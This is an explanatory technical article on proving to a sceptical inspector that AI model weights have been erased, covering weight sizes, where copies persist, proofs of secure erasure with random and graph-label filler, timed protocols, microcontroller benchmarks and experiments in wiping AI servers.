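# Proving that AI model weights have been erased

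## What must be erased and what a proof can claim

Verified erasure of AI model weights means showing, to someone who does not trust the owner, that a trained AI model is gone from a set of machines. The need arises mainly in proposals for international agreements on AI, where a state might agree to give up a model that its rivals consider dangerous and the rivals would want evidence that it had done so. Companies can face a smaller version of the problem, for instance when a customer's licence to run a supplier's model expires. Cryptographers, chip makers and quantum physicists have worked on different parts of the problem, and their methods establish different things.

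### The weights and their size

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that calculates with them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the program's output is useful. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own servers, without going through the developer.

That makes them valuable. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI threats, repeats Nevo and colleagues' explanation that the weights are the product of the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training, and that in some cases a thief who obtains them can use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes 262 security controls to protect weights against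 organised criminals and insiders.

Despite their value, the weights take up little room. Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, the French company Mistral, lets anyone download the weights. Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, plus 1.6 billion for handling images. Only 52 billion are active at any one step. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, a news report on the release, the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks and uses four of them, plus a shared one, for each calculation. The next calculation may need a different four, so a server has to keep all 128 available, and erasing the model means erasing the full 1.05 trillion parameters.

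The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Anyone who holds the weights can round them to fewer bits after training, which is called quantisation, but this loses some accuracy. The table gives the size of Mistral Large 4 and the time needed to copy it over a 10 Gb/s connection and a 400 Gb/s link. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's self-published account of experiments with wiping AI servers, gives 400 Gb/s as the regular speed inside data centres.

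| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 10 Gb/s | Time at 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 TB | 28 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 8 | 1.05 TB | 14 minutes | 21 seconds |
| 4 | 0.53 TB | 7 minutes | 11 seconds |

An ordinary 2 TB drive holds the 8-bit version with room to spare. The times assume that the receiving storage can write data as fast as it arrives, which it may not. When samdorey filled a 1 TB drive, the writing speed soon fell far below the advertised figure, and the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Copying the model onto a single cheap drive would probably take an hour or two, and copying it onto several drives in parallel would take much less.

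Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computing), while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Mistral Large 3 was trained on about 3,000 GPUs, according to The Decoder. Every example in the documentation for its successor, Mistral Large 4, runs the model on eight, according to news.at. An owner who wanted to keep using a forbidden model in secret would therefore need to hide only one server.

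Rounding also makes it harder to define what the owner has promised to erase. The 4-bit and 16-bit files have different contents, but for most purposes they are the same model, and so is a version that the owner has trained a little further. An agreement that identified the model by one file's checksum would miss the others, so the promise must also cover versions derived from the original weights.

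### Where the weights sit

While a model runs, its weights sit in the memory of the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), which need them on every pass through the network. In a data centre this memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mounted right beside the processor. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, points out that the weights are unencrypted in HBM even on Nvidia GPUs in confidential-computing mode. In this mode the hardware blocks unauthorised software from reading the memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server, but encrypting the memory itself would slow every access too much.

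The weights normally pass through the server's drives and main memory on their way to the accelerator, and either may keep a copy. samdorey counts anything that stores information as memory, including the registers and caches inside the processors, and notes that network switches have memory too.

Training leaves many more copies behind. Barnett describes how developers train a frontier model as many instances on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights from which training can resume after a fault, and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model. An encrypted backup also counts as a copy as long as the key survives somewhere. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on detecting the theft of weights, observes that an attacker who copied an archived model from a backup service would probably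 find it encrypted, and would then need to steal only a small key from another server. A developer that sells access through cloud companies also has weights on its partners' servers, under other administrators and perhaps in another country.

A spare copy can exist, then, without anyone having meant to keep one. An honest owner may not know how many there are.

### Erasure and unlearning

Machine unlearning differs from erasing weights, although people also call it deletion. It removes something from a model and leaves the owner with a working model that has as many weights as before. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes methods that aim to eliminate dangerous information from a model's parameters so that nobody can get the model to produce it. In data protection, the aim is to remove the influence of one person's records.

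Unlearning and erasure therefore need different checks. After unlearning, someone has to establish that an influence is gone from weights that still exist. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which discusses tests for personal data in AI models, says this makes approximate methods, which avoid training the model again, hard to verify. It adds that removing some records can leave others more exposed. Checking erasure is a plainer, physical matter of whether any storage still holds the weights.

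An owner who has promised to give up a model can't keep that promise by training it to behave differently. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A little more training on a relevant task brings them back. If the worry is what the model can do, the owner has to erase the weights.

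### An inspection

Suppose a state has agreed to give up a model the size of Mistral Large 4, and inspectors from a rival state arrive at the data centre that ran it. The owner's engineers open a terminal and show the inspectors that the weights folder is empty.

This is very weak evidence. Deleting a file normally removes the entry that points to the data and leaves the data in place until something else overwrites it. The engineers also control the software that produces the on-screen listing. In cryptographic terms, the owner (or the owner's machine) is the prover and the inspectors are the verifier, and a proof is useful only if it would convince a verifier who does not trust the prover. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that attempts to cheat come from states with ample resources. Evidence that would satisfy an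 honest company's auditor may be inadequate for a state that can rewrite its own drives' software.

The owner is unlikely to let inspectors read every drive, because the machines hold other models and other people's data, and because an inspector who can search for the weights can also copy them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), treats confidentiality, above all protection against theft, as a condition that any verification scheme has to meet. A good proof of erasure convinces the verifier without revealing what the machines held before.

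The physical part of the visit poses fewer problems. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors who check the identifiers of AI chips against the owner's declared inventory and review the records of large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

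Next the inspectors must decide which devices the proof will cover. This set of devices, called the boundary, should include the accelerators, the servers' main memory, the drives, the switches, and the spare drives in the storeroom. samdorey adds that the owner has to wipe everything inside the boundary at once, since weights could otherwise move from a disk that hasn't been wiped yet to one that the inspectors have already approved.

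How much unerased memory the inspectors can tolerate depends on the size of the model. A little memory on each machine always escapes the wipe, because the wiping program has to run somewhere. samdorey expects that a minimal operating system would keep this below 1 GiB, or 1.07 GB. If that figure is per server, the unerased memory on one server is far too small for a 4-bit copy of 525 GB, but 490 servers together could hold it. In a large data centre, the inspectors therefore have to add up the unerased memory on all the machines as well as check each one.

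### What "deleted" can mean

When the owner says that the model has been deleted, the inspectors could take this as any of the following claims.

- This device now holds nothing else. The servers inside the boundary contain data that the inspectors supplied, and no room remains for the weights.
- This particular copy was destroyed. The backup that the inspectors sealed last month, say, is now unreadable for good.
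- No copy exists anywhere, in this data centre or outside it.

These claims are easy to confuse, and proving one does not always prove another. If a device holds only the inspectors' data, any copy that was stored entirely on it is gone. But destroying one copy does not clear the device, which may hold another in a different folder. Neither result rules out a copy on a drive that left the building before the inspectors came. To show that no copy exists anywhere by clearing devices, the inspectors would have to clear every storage device in the world.

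Nuclear inspection, the usual model for such visits, has less of this difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's method as a combination of accounts of declared nuclear material, inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The accounts are informative because a kilogram of uranium in one store cannot also be in another. Weights can be copied without changing the original, so even a complete and correct inventory of the original reveals nothing about copies.

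Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem", referring to the worldwide claim that no copies remain anywhere. Barnett argues that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that every copy is gone, even if it is. This would hurt honest owners as well as cheats, since rivals could not tell them apart. For an open-weight model, the claim is hopeless from the day of release. O'Brien and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which says that once the public can download the weights, nobody can withdraw all the copies. Mistral (2025) now lists Mistral Large 3 as deprecated, with a date of 31 October 2026, and directs customers to its successor. But the company released that model openly, and retiring it does not delete the copies people have downloaded.

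Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction for verifying AI agreements in general. One task is to check that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and the other is to show that there are no undeclared uses, for example in a hidden data centre. They propose technical tools for both, together with whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work.

Methods for proving erasure support different claims. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier has the prover fill a device's memory with data of the verifier's choosing, to show that the device holds nothing else. Sanitising a drive, which means treating it so that not even a laboratory can recover the old contents, destroys only the copies on that drive. Attested hardware also covers only particular copies. A chip signs a statement about the software and state of its machine, which can support the claim that the machine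 has overwritten its memory or destroyed a key. Nvidia's GPUs already contain a building block for this. In confidential mode, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security engine on the chip overwrites freed memory in response to signed commands. Certified deletion, a quantum technique, lets the recipient of one encrypted message prove that it has given up any chance of reading it. For the claim that no copy exists anywhere, inspectors have only circumstantial evidence, such as a custody record that traces where the weights have been since training, or the log proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which would record a short cryptographic fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre by wire.

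## Proving erasure by filling the memory

Proofs of secure erasure rely on the fact that a memory can hold only a limited amount of data. The idea comes from research on small, cheap devices such as wireless sensors. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik looked for a way to clear malicious software from a sensor before loading new software, without special security hardware or sending anyone to the device. They also mention that an owner may need to erase proprietary code from a device remotely, which is closer to the case of AI weights.

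### Sending random data and reading it back

Let the memory hold n bits. The simplest version of the protocol has four steps.

1. The verifier generates n random bits and sends them to the device.
2. The device writes them into its memory, overwriting whatever was there.
3. When the last bit has arrived, the device reads out the whole memory and sends the n bits back.
4. The verifier compares the reply with the original.

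Suppose the prover tries to keep b bits of its old data. It then has only n − b bits in which to store n random bits. A memory of that size has at most 2^(n−b) possible states, so the prover can produce at most 2^(n−b) different replies, while the verifier picked one of 2^n equally likely strings. The chance of a correct reply is therefore at most 2^(−b). A prover that keeps 20 bits passes at most about once in a million attempts, and one that keeps 100 bits has no realistic chance. More computing power does not help, because nobody can compress random data.

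The verifier must send everything before it accepts any part of the reply. Otherwise the prover could return the early bits while the later ones were still arriving, and would need almost no memory. The device also needs a program to receive and send the data. Perito and Tsudik put this program in a small read-only memory, which an attacker can read but not change.

According to Perito and Tsudik's review, Gratzer and Naccache had already proposed sending random values to a device and reading them back, but only for the working memory of small devices such as SIM cards, and had shown it only on one very simple 8-bit chip. Perito and Tsudik extended the method to all the storage on a device. samdorey takes the same approach to wiping AI servers.

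### A shorter reply

Returning all the data doubles the traffic, which is a burden for a battery-powered sensor. The natural remedy is for the device to return a short digest of the data, computed with a hash function. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string that nobody can predict without doing the computation.

A plain hash fails here because the prover can compute it as the data arrives, discarding each block after updating the running result. It ends up with the correct digest but has stored almost nothing, so its old data can stay in memory.

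Perito and Tsudik's solution is a keyed checksum, or message authentication code, which depends on a secret key as well as on the data. The verifier uses the last 128 or more bits of the random data as the key. The prover cannot start computing the checksum until the key arrives, and by then it must have all the earlier data in memory. It returns only the checksum, which is a few dozen bytes at most.

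Returning all the data is a secure proof however much computing power the prover has, but the short reply is secure only if the checksum is cryptographically strong. Perito and Tsudik only sketch an argument for the short reply's security. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* that this sketch leaves open which properties the checksum needs for the protocol to be secure.

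The verifier can avoid sending new software after the test by encrypting it and sending the encrypted version in place of random data. Until the device has the key, the encrypted software is as unpredictable as random bits, so it fills the memory just as well. Once the device passes the test, the verifier sends the key and the device decrypts the software.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The verifier must know how much memory the device has. Perito and Tsudik assume that the memory has a fixed size, that attacks are purely in software and that nobody has altered the hardware. They note that no software-only check of a device can succeed against altered hardware. At a data centre, the inspectors therefore have to establish by other means that the owner has declared all the memory. An owner with one undeclared drive could keep the weights there, fill everything else with the inspectors'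 data and pass the test.

The other large assumption is that the prover has no outside help while the protocol runs. If a second machine can receive the random data, store it and compute the answer, the device being tested only has to pass messages along. Later authors call this the isolation assumption. Perito and Tsudik propose enforcing it by jamming. The radio chip on their sensor can be set to process only signals within a certain range of strength, and the verifier would transmit above that range to drown out signals from any other machine.

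They tried the protocol on a MicaZ, a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory to erase. The radio is specified for 31,250 bytes per second, but the sensor received only about 11,000, so the random data took about 59 seconds to arrive. Computing the checksum over the whole memory then took 28.3, 88 or 95 seconds, depending on which of three standard algorithms the sensor used. The whole process took about 1.5 to 2.5 minutes.

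The test also showed that the program was too large to be made read-only on the sensor's chip. The chip can lock only 4 KB of its memory against overwriting, but the simplest version of the protocol took up 11.3 KB and the version with the fastest checksum took up 21 KB. Perito and Tsudik expected that careful optimisation would shrink the code, and they mention other kinds of read-only memory.

### Checking a sample of the memory

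Computing the checksum took longer than the radio transmission in two of the three cases, so Perito and Tsudik also considered checking only part of the memory. They borrowed a technique that Ateniese and colleagues had devised for checking that a remote storage service still has a customer's files. The verifier divides the memory into d blocks. After the device has stored the data, the verifier sends a key and a short random seed, from which the device computes which t blocks to include in the checksum.

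If the prover has failed to store m of the d blocks, each block on the list is a missing one with probability m/d. The chance that the list contains at least one missing block, so that the prover fails, is

1 − (1 − m/d)^t.

In Perito and Tsudik's example, the device has 640 KB of memory in 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes. The prover has used 51 blocks, or 1%, for something else, and the verifier checks 512. Perito and Tsudik give the detection probability as 99.94%, but their formula gives about 99.4%, since 0.99 to the power of 512 is about 0.0058. The risk of failing to detect this is therefore about 0.6%, ten times what their figure implies. The discrepancy may be a misplaced digit. To reach 99.94%, the verifier would have to check about 740 blocks. Never checking the same block twice would raise the probability for 512 checks only to about 99.5%.

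The formula is useful for very large memories because the number of checks depends on the fraction of the data that is missing, not on the total amount. A 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 (525 GB) hidden in 100 TB of storage would displace 0.525% of the random data, and about 1,300 checks would have a 99.9% chance of exposing it. In 1,000 TB, the same copy would displace a tenth of that share, so the inspectors would need about ten times as many checks. Sampling shortens only the reply, so the verifier still has to send enough random data to fill the whole memory.

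### Replacing the random data with a seed

Perito and Tsudik left open how to send less data. Choi and colleagues had already proposed, for sensor networks, sending a short seed that the device expands into enough random-looking numbers to fill its memory. Perito and Tsudik explain that this fails because the device can save memory by storing only the seed and recomputing any of the numbers when it needs them.

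The filler therefore has to be hard to regenerate in pieces. Stefan Dziembowski, Tomasz Kazana and Daniel Wichs found the first solution. Their preprint, *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (2010), describes hash functions that a device cannot compute if its storage is below some size, but can compute with slightly more. The published version, *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (2011), adds that such a function has a short description, so the verifier can send little data and still force the device to use its whole memory.

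The construction depends on labelling a graph of numbered nodes connected by arrows, in which no path of arrows leads back to where it started. Each node's label is the hash of its number together with the labels of all the nodes whose arrows point to it. The seed determines which hash function the device uses. To compute a label, the device must first have the labels that feed into it, which in turn depend on earlier labels.

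### A four-node example

A graph has four nodes, with arrows from 1 to 2, from 1 and 2 to 3, and from 2 and 3 to 4. The device has room for two labels, plus a little working space. At the end it must hold the labels of nodes 3 and 4.

A real hash function takes too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy one that adds the seed, the node's number and the labels that feed into the node, squares the sum, and keeps the last two digits. The verifier sends the seed 14.

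| Node | Calculation | First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (14 + 1)² = 225 | 25 | empty |
| 2 | (14 + 2 + 25)² = 1,681 | 25 | 81 |
| 3 | (14 + 3 + 25 + 81)² = 15,129 | 29 | 81 |
| 4 | (14 + 4 + 81 + 29)² = 16,384 | 29 | 84 |

The device overwrites label 1 with label 3, because node 4 does not need label 1, and then overwrites label 2 with label 4. It finishes with the labels 29 and 84 and has used only its two slots. The verifier then asks for the label of node 3 or node 4, chosen at random, and an honest device looks it up.

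Suppose the prover has kept old data in one of the slots and can store only one label. It may choose which label to store, and it may use some spare working space to recompute the others. The next table shows how many times it must run the hash function before it can answer.

| Label kept | Asked for node 3 | Asked for node 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Node 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Node 3 | 0 | 3 |
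| Node 4 | 3 | 0 |

Whichever label the prover keeps, it needs three runs to answer at least one of the two questions. It can always find the right answer eventually, so the verifier learns something only if the prover runs out of time or memory first. With four nodes the delay is tiny, so cryptographers look for large graphs in which the delay is long even when only a small fraction of the labels is missing.

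### How much a labelled graph proves

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs used a pebble game to show how much memory a device needs to compute a graph's labels. A pebble on a node means that the node's label is in memory. The player may place a pebble on a node only when all the nodes that feed into it have pebbles, and may remove a pebble at any time. The number of pebbles in use stands for memory and the number of moves for time. If no player can finish with fewer than a certain number of pebbles, a device that stores whole labels needs enough memory for that many labels.

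A cheat need not store whole labels, however. It could combine two of them by XOR, which merges two strings of bits into one of the same length, and later recover either label using the other. *Separating the Pebbling Model from the Random Oracle Model* (de Rezende, Engström and Reyzin, 2026) constructs a family of proofs of space, in which a party shows that it is using a large amount of storage. For this family, an algorithm that combines labels by XOR can be significantly more efficient than any that follows the rules of the pebble game. The paper shows the same for memory-hard functions, which need a lot of memory to compute. According to *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders*, a proof of secure erasure is for the most part equivalent to a memory-hard function, so a security argument for an erasure protocol should not rely on counting pebbles alone.

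The 2011 protocol's other weakness is that it is slow. The work needed to compute the labels grows with the square of the memory size. A memory of 1 TB is about 120 million times as large as one of 8 KB, so filling it would take about 15 quadrillion times as much work.

*Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) observes that the protocols known at the time required either the verifier to send as much data as the memory held or the device to do quadratic work, and that both are impractical once the memory reaches gigabytes. Its graph-based protocol needs little communication, and the work grows only slightly faster than the memory. In exchange, it provides what the paper calls a slightly more relaxed security guarantee. Gil-Pons and colleagues report that the protocol provably erases only 1/32 of the memory.

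The proof covers far too little memory to show that AI weights have been erased. On a server with 2 TB of memory, it would cover 62.5 GB, and the other 1,937 GB could hold three complete 4-bit copies of Mistral Large 4. An honest device would overwrite much more than this minimum, but the inspectors do not assume that the device is honest.

Karvelas and Kiayias also proposed a protocol without graphs, based on hash functions that are hard to invert. Its security proof assumes that the prover cannot run the hash function while the verifier is asking questions. Gil-Pons and colleagues write that they do not know how anyone could enforce this.

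### Timing the replies instead of isolating the device

All the protocols so far need the device to be cut off from helpers. Jamming is one way to do this, but Trujillo-Rasua (2019) notes in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* that attackers can get around it and that it may be illegal in some radio bands. The alternative is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. This is manageable for a sensor but much less so for a hall full of servers with cables running out of it.

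Trujillo-Rasua proposed using distance bounding to limit how far away the helper can be. The verifier sends a question, starts a clock and rejects any reply that takes too long. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 metres in a microsecond. The signal has to go out and back, so a reply that arrives within one microsecond must have come from a device within 150 metres. Each microsecond that the verifier allows for processing adds 150 metres to this limit, so the device should only have to look up the answer.

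Trujillo-Rasua proved that, under the usual assumptions of such analyses, no protocol can resist a helper at zero distance, but a secure protocol exists for any minimum distance greater than zero. The proof treats messages as abstract symbols and does not give the probability that cheating succeeds. It also does not cover an attack that frees memory during the test. The device in this protocol moves from state to state in a large table as the verifier's questions arrive, and the attacker can discard states that later questions can no longer reach.

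Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, found that attack and designed three protocols with numerical guarantees. Each protocol begins with a slow phase, in which the device fills its memory with either random data from the verifier or graph labels computed from a seed. A fast phase follows, with many short rounds in which the verifier asks for one randomly chosen block and times the reply. The verifier accepts only if every answer was correct and arrived within the time limit.

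Bursuc and colleagues assume a helper with unlimited memory and computing power that sees every earlier question and may refill the device's memory with anything between rounds. Its only restriction is that it cannot act between a question and its reply. They prove that refilling the memory does not help. Each question is random and independent of the others, so the best contents for one round are the best for every round. If the prover answers a single question correctly with probability p, it therefore survives r rounds with probability at most p^r.

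A prover cannot recompute a missing block of random data, but with enough time it can recompute a missing graph label. The time limit must therefore allow fewer hash computations than recomputing a missing label takes. In the four-node example, it must allow fewer than three. A prover that can store only one label then fails one of the two possible questions, so its chance of passing r rounds is at most (1/2)^r.

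Real graphs need the same property on a larger scale. However the prover chooses which labels to keep, each label it discards must leave at least one question that takes a long chain of computations to answer. Cryptographers call such graphs depth-robust. Earlier depth-robust graphs guaranteed only one long chain, which is not enough if the verifier asks about one random block at a time. Earlier proofs also left a large part of the device's memory unverified. That does little harm in a proof of space, but in a proof of erasure, old data can survive there. The new graph can also be computed in place, as in the example, so the device needs hardly any memory beyond what it fills.

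Apart from a negligible term, the bound that follows has the same form as the sampling formula. If a prover has room for only a share s of the labels, it passes r rounds with probability at most s^r. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 KB of memory and a 6 KB piece of malware. The prover has room for 94% of the labels, and 0.94 to the power of 112 is just under 1 in 1,000, so 112 rounds are enough. (One line of their calculation subtracts 5 KB instead of 6, which would require 135 rounds.)

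This bound applies to a prover that never guesses, meaning that it runs the hash function only on inputs that belong to the graph and gives only answers that are certain to be right. It may still split, compress or combine the labels in any way, so the XOR trick does not undermine the proof. If the prover may guess, the proof has to count each 256-bit label as somewhat shorter. In the 100 KB example, if the time limit allows up to 15 hash computations, each label counts as about 240 bits, and the bound then guarantees nothing about a 6 KB remnant. Bursuc and colleagues consider the no-guessing assumption plausible and leave narrowing the gap between the two cases to future work.

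Bursuc and colleagues' third protocol saves time by using many small graphs instead of one large one. The chains in the large graph are far longer than necessary, since no realistic prover can do more than a few hash computations within the time limit. Filling 8 KB with 256-bit labels takes 38,398 hash computations with the large graph and 11,744 with the small ones. They did not time the fast phase, but they estimated from work on Bluetooth ranging that 128 rounds would take about 10 seconds.

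Timing excludes only helpers beyond a certain distance. In a data centre, the next rack is a few metres away, well within any distance that inspectors could enforce, so they would have to wipe all the nearby machines together. Timing also doesn't stop a conspirator who already holds the old data from sending it back after the test.

### Comparing the protocols on real devices

Until recently nobody had run these protocols side by side. Gil-Pons and colleagues programmed seven of them on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the CC2652, F5529 and FR5994. These are small chips like those in household gadgets, running at 16 to 48 MHz. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier, communicating with them over Bluetooth. Where a protocol uses a hash function, the researchers tried up to six implementations, including two that use special circuits in some of the chips.

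The table gives the total time in seconds with the fastest hash implementation in each case. Karame and Li's 2015 protocol is an attempt to make Perito and Tsudik's more efficient.

| Protocol | Share of memory erased | CC2652, 8 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | F5529, 2 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, keyed checksum (2010) | all, no formal proof | 23.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Karame and Li's variant (2015) | all, no formal proof | 23.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
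| Graph labels, quadratic work (2011) | all | 1.9 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| Graph labels, less work (2014) | 1/32 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 16.7 |
| Random data, timed questions (2024) | 90% | 29.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| One large graph, timed questions (2024) | 90% | 8.7 | 13.3 | 31.1 |
| Small graphs, timed questions (2024) | 90% | 7.2 | 9.3 | 18.3 |

No protocol was fastest everywhere. Connection speed mattered more than earlier work had suggested. The CC2652 has the fastest processor of the three chips but received random data most slowly, taking 23 seconds for 8 KB, or about 350 bytes per second. Perito and Tsudik's sensor had received data about 30 times as fast in 2010. Gil-Pons and colleagues attribute the delay to the chip's modern Bluetooth software, which every message must pass through. The other two chips used a much simpler radio module.

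The 2011 protocol performed well despite its quadratic work because the memories were tiny and each step took little computation. At 8 KB, it already performed worse than the 2014 protocol.

On the FR5994, the fastest times for the graph protocols all came from aeshash, a hash function that Gil-Pons and colleagues included only to see how much the chip's encryption circuit would help. They warn that nobody has analysed its security thoroughly. With blake3, an established hash function, the same four protocols took between 15.7 and 48.7 seconds. However, blake3's code occupied up to 24.7 KB, about twelve times the 2 KB being erased, and the device cannot erase the code while running it.

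For the three protocols with timed questions, Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 rounds. With 8 KB of memory, this guarantees that the device has erased 90% of it, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating prover passes. The figure agrees with the bound that Bursuc and colleagues proved for random data. The 8 KB consists of 256 blocks of 256 bits. A prover that keeps a tenth of the memory will answer wrongly for at least 24 of the blocks, so its chance of passing is at most 232/256 in each round and about 0.0009 over all 71. Proving that 99% has been erased would take hundreds of rounds.

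A guarantee covering 90% of 100 TB of storage would be of little use against hidden weights, because the remaining 10 TB could hold 19 copies of the 4-bit model. To rule out even one copy, the inspectors would need at least the 1,300 or so checks calculated above, and each check would now be a timed round.

Gil-Pons and colleagues recommend random data with timed questions when the memory is large, the connection is fast and security must be high, which is roughly the situation in an inspection of AI servers. But they extrapolated this from tests on at most 8 KB of memory, using programs that they say would need adapting before real use. They erased only a fixed block of each chip's memory, because erasing more risked overwriting data that the running program needed.

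These protocols also show only that a device can no longer use its old data. They do not try to prevent a laboratory from recovering traces of it, and both Gil-Pons and colleagues and Bursuc and colleagues state this limit explicitly. It hardly matters for malware, since code that only a laboratory can read cannot run. But the owner of model weights keeps the drives after the inspectors leave and may well have a laboratory, so they could try to read back any traces of the weights that survive beneath the random data.

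## Erasing AI servers and their drives

The tests described above erased a few kilobytes on microcontrollers. An AI server holds terabytes and needs an operating system and drivers to work. The engineering firm Amodo Design has tried to apply the same idea to a server with Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs and to a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. Amodo self-published samdorey's post about this work on Substack, without peer review. The post is undated but was online by 7 July 2026. In a correction, samdorey replaced the original timings, which had left out part of a security requirement.

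Amodo wants to use wipes for routine monitoring of AI data centres. Regular wipes, combined with network taps and re-running some of the work, would help a verifier check that the owner has declared everything a cluster does. These wipes should take minutes. Inspectors who want to see one model erased need only a single wipe, and could probably accept one that takes a day or two.

### Getting past the operating system

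A program on an ordinary computer writes to virtual addresses. The operating system assigns these addresses in blocks called pages, and a part of the processor called the memory management unit translates them into physical locations. When physical memory is full, the operating system moves some pages to disk and brings them back when a program needs them, so a program can appear to have more memory than the machine contains.

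A program could fail to wipe a server's memory even if it wrote a terabyte of filler and every write succeeded, because the operating system might have moved some of the filler to disk and never given the program access to other parts of the physical memory.

Linux has a way around this, a special file called /dev/mem that represents the raw physical memory. Most standard versions of Linux disable it because malware could use it to read and change the operating system's memory. Amodo's engineers could switch it on by building Linux from scratch, but the operating system still paused their program, moved its pages to disk, or shut it down to get the memory back. samdorey concludes that the wiping program has to run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can turn off the movement of pages to disk. Even there, it can't fill all of the memory, because the machine crashes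 if the operating system needs more and none is left.

The engineers first got the process working on the Raspberry Pi. They built a minimal version of Linux, without display drivers, which the Pi loaded over the network each time it started. They monitored the machine over a serial cable. The hardest part was working out which areas of memory the program could safely overwrite, since any mistake crashed either the program or the whole machine. The program eventually filled more than 1,900 MB of the Pi's 2 GB of memory and all of the attached solid-state drive.

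This first version was slow, so they spread the work over several processor cores and used instructions that perform the same calculation on several numbers at once. They also reduced memory use. The program needs a list of the labels that feed into each new one, so it stores the list where the new label will go and then overwrites it with that label.

### Memory that the wipe can't cover

The operating system, the drivers and some encryption keys have to stay in memory while the wipe runs. The engineers can reinstall a full operating system afterwards. samdorey estimates less than 1 GiB of unerased memory, a target that Amodo has not yet reached on a GPU server. A server needs GPU drivers to fill its GPUs' memory, and samdorey writes that keeping these drivers small needs further work.

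Wiping everything at once is fairly easy on a single server. The verifier treats the main memory and the drives as one long list of locations and asks for random entries from the whole list, so the prover can't predict which entry it will request next. Wiping several connected servers is harder because the verifier may be unable to see the traffic between them. Inspectors would have to fill all the servers together or unplug the cables that connect them.

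Wiping network switches is still an open problem. A data centre has separate switches for outside traffic, for traffic between GPUs and for management, and samdorey lists wiping them as future work.

### Sending the filler or generating it

Amodo's engineers had to choose between sending random filler data to the machine and having the machine generate it from a seed. samdorey estimates that an entire rack needs 500 TB of filler, which would take about 2 hours and 47 minutes to send over a 400 Gb/s link. A site with 100 racks would need 100 such links to finish in the same time, or almost 12 days with one.

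Amodo chose to generate the filler on the machine, using the graph labels of Bursuc and colleagues. This removes the network from the calculation, but the machine must do much more computing and the proof then depends on the time limit.

### The 61-hour wipe

Only labels that are hard to recompute work as filler. To compute them, the program also has to compute many other labels, which samdorey calls scaffolding, and then discard the scaffolding. The table shows samdorey's calculation for 130 GiB of memory.

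| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Labels of 32 bytes that fit into 130 GiB | 4.4 billion |
| Labels to compute, including scaffolding | 9.1 trillion |
| Labels computed for each one kept | 2,084 |
| Hash computations per second | 40.9 million |
| Time | about 61 hours |

A single graph this large is far more than the verifier needs, so Amodo, like Bursuc and colleagues in their third protocol, used many small ones. The time limit determines how small they can be. samdorey assumes 1 ms, in which the server's CPU can do 40,900 hash computations. In Amodo's version of the graph, the minimum number of computations needed to recover a missing label is always a power of two, and the smallest such power above 40,900 is 65,536.

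A graph of this size produces 65,536 usable labels, which fill 2 MiB, so the program divides the 130 GiB into 66,560 chunks. According to samdorey, the scaffolding per usable label grows roughly with the square of the base-2 logarithm of the number of usable labels. That square is about 32² for the single large graph and 16² for a small one, so using small graphs cuts the computing to about a quarter, or some 15 hours. The rest of the improvement comes from working on many chunks at once. Amodo used 32 processor threads, and if the measured hash rate is for one thread, 32 threads would fill 130 GiB in about half an hour.

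The GPUs fill their own memory in the same way, but with a different hash function. Recovering a missing label in their graphs takes at least 32,768 computations. After timing several hash functions on short inputs, the engineers chose BLAKE3 for the GPUs and a function built from the AES cipher for the CPU, which has special instructions for AES. Each processor is fast at its own function, so the owner gains little by using the GPUs to recompute labels that belong in the CPU's memory.

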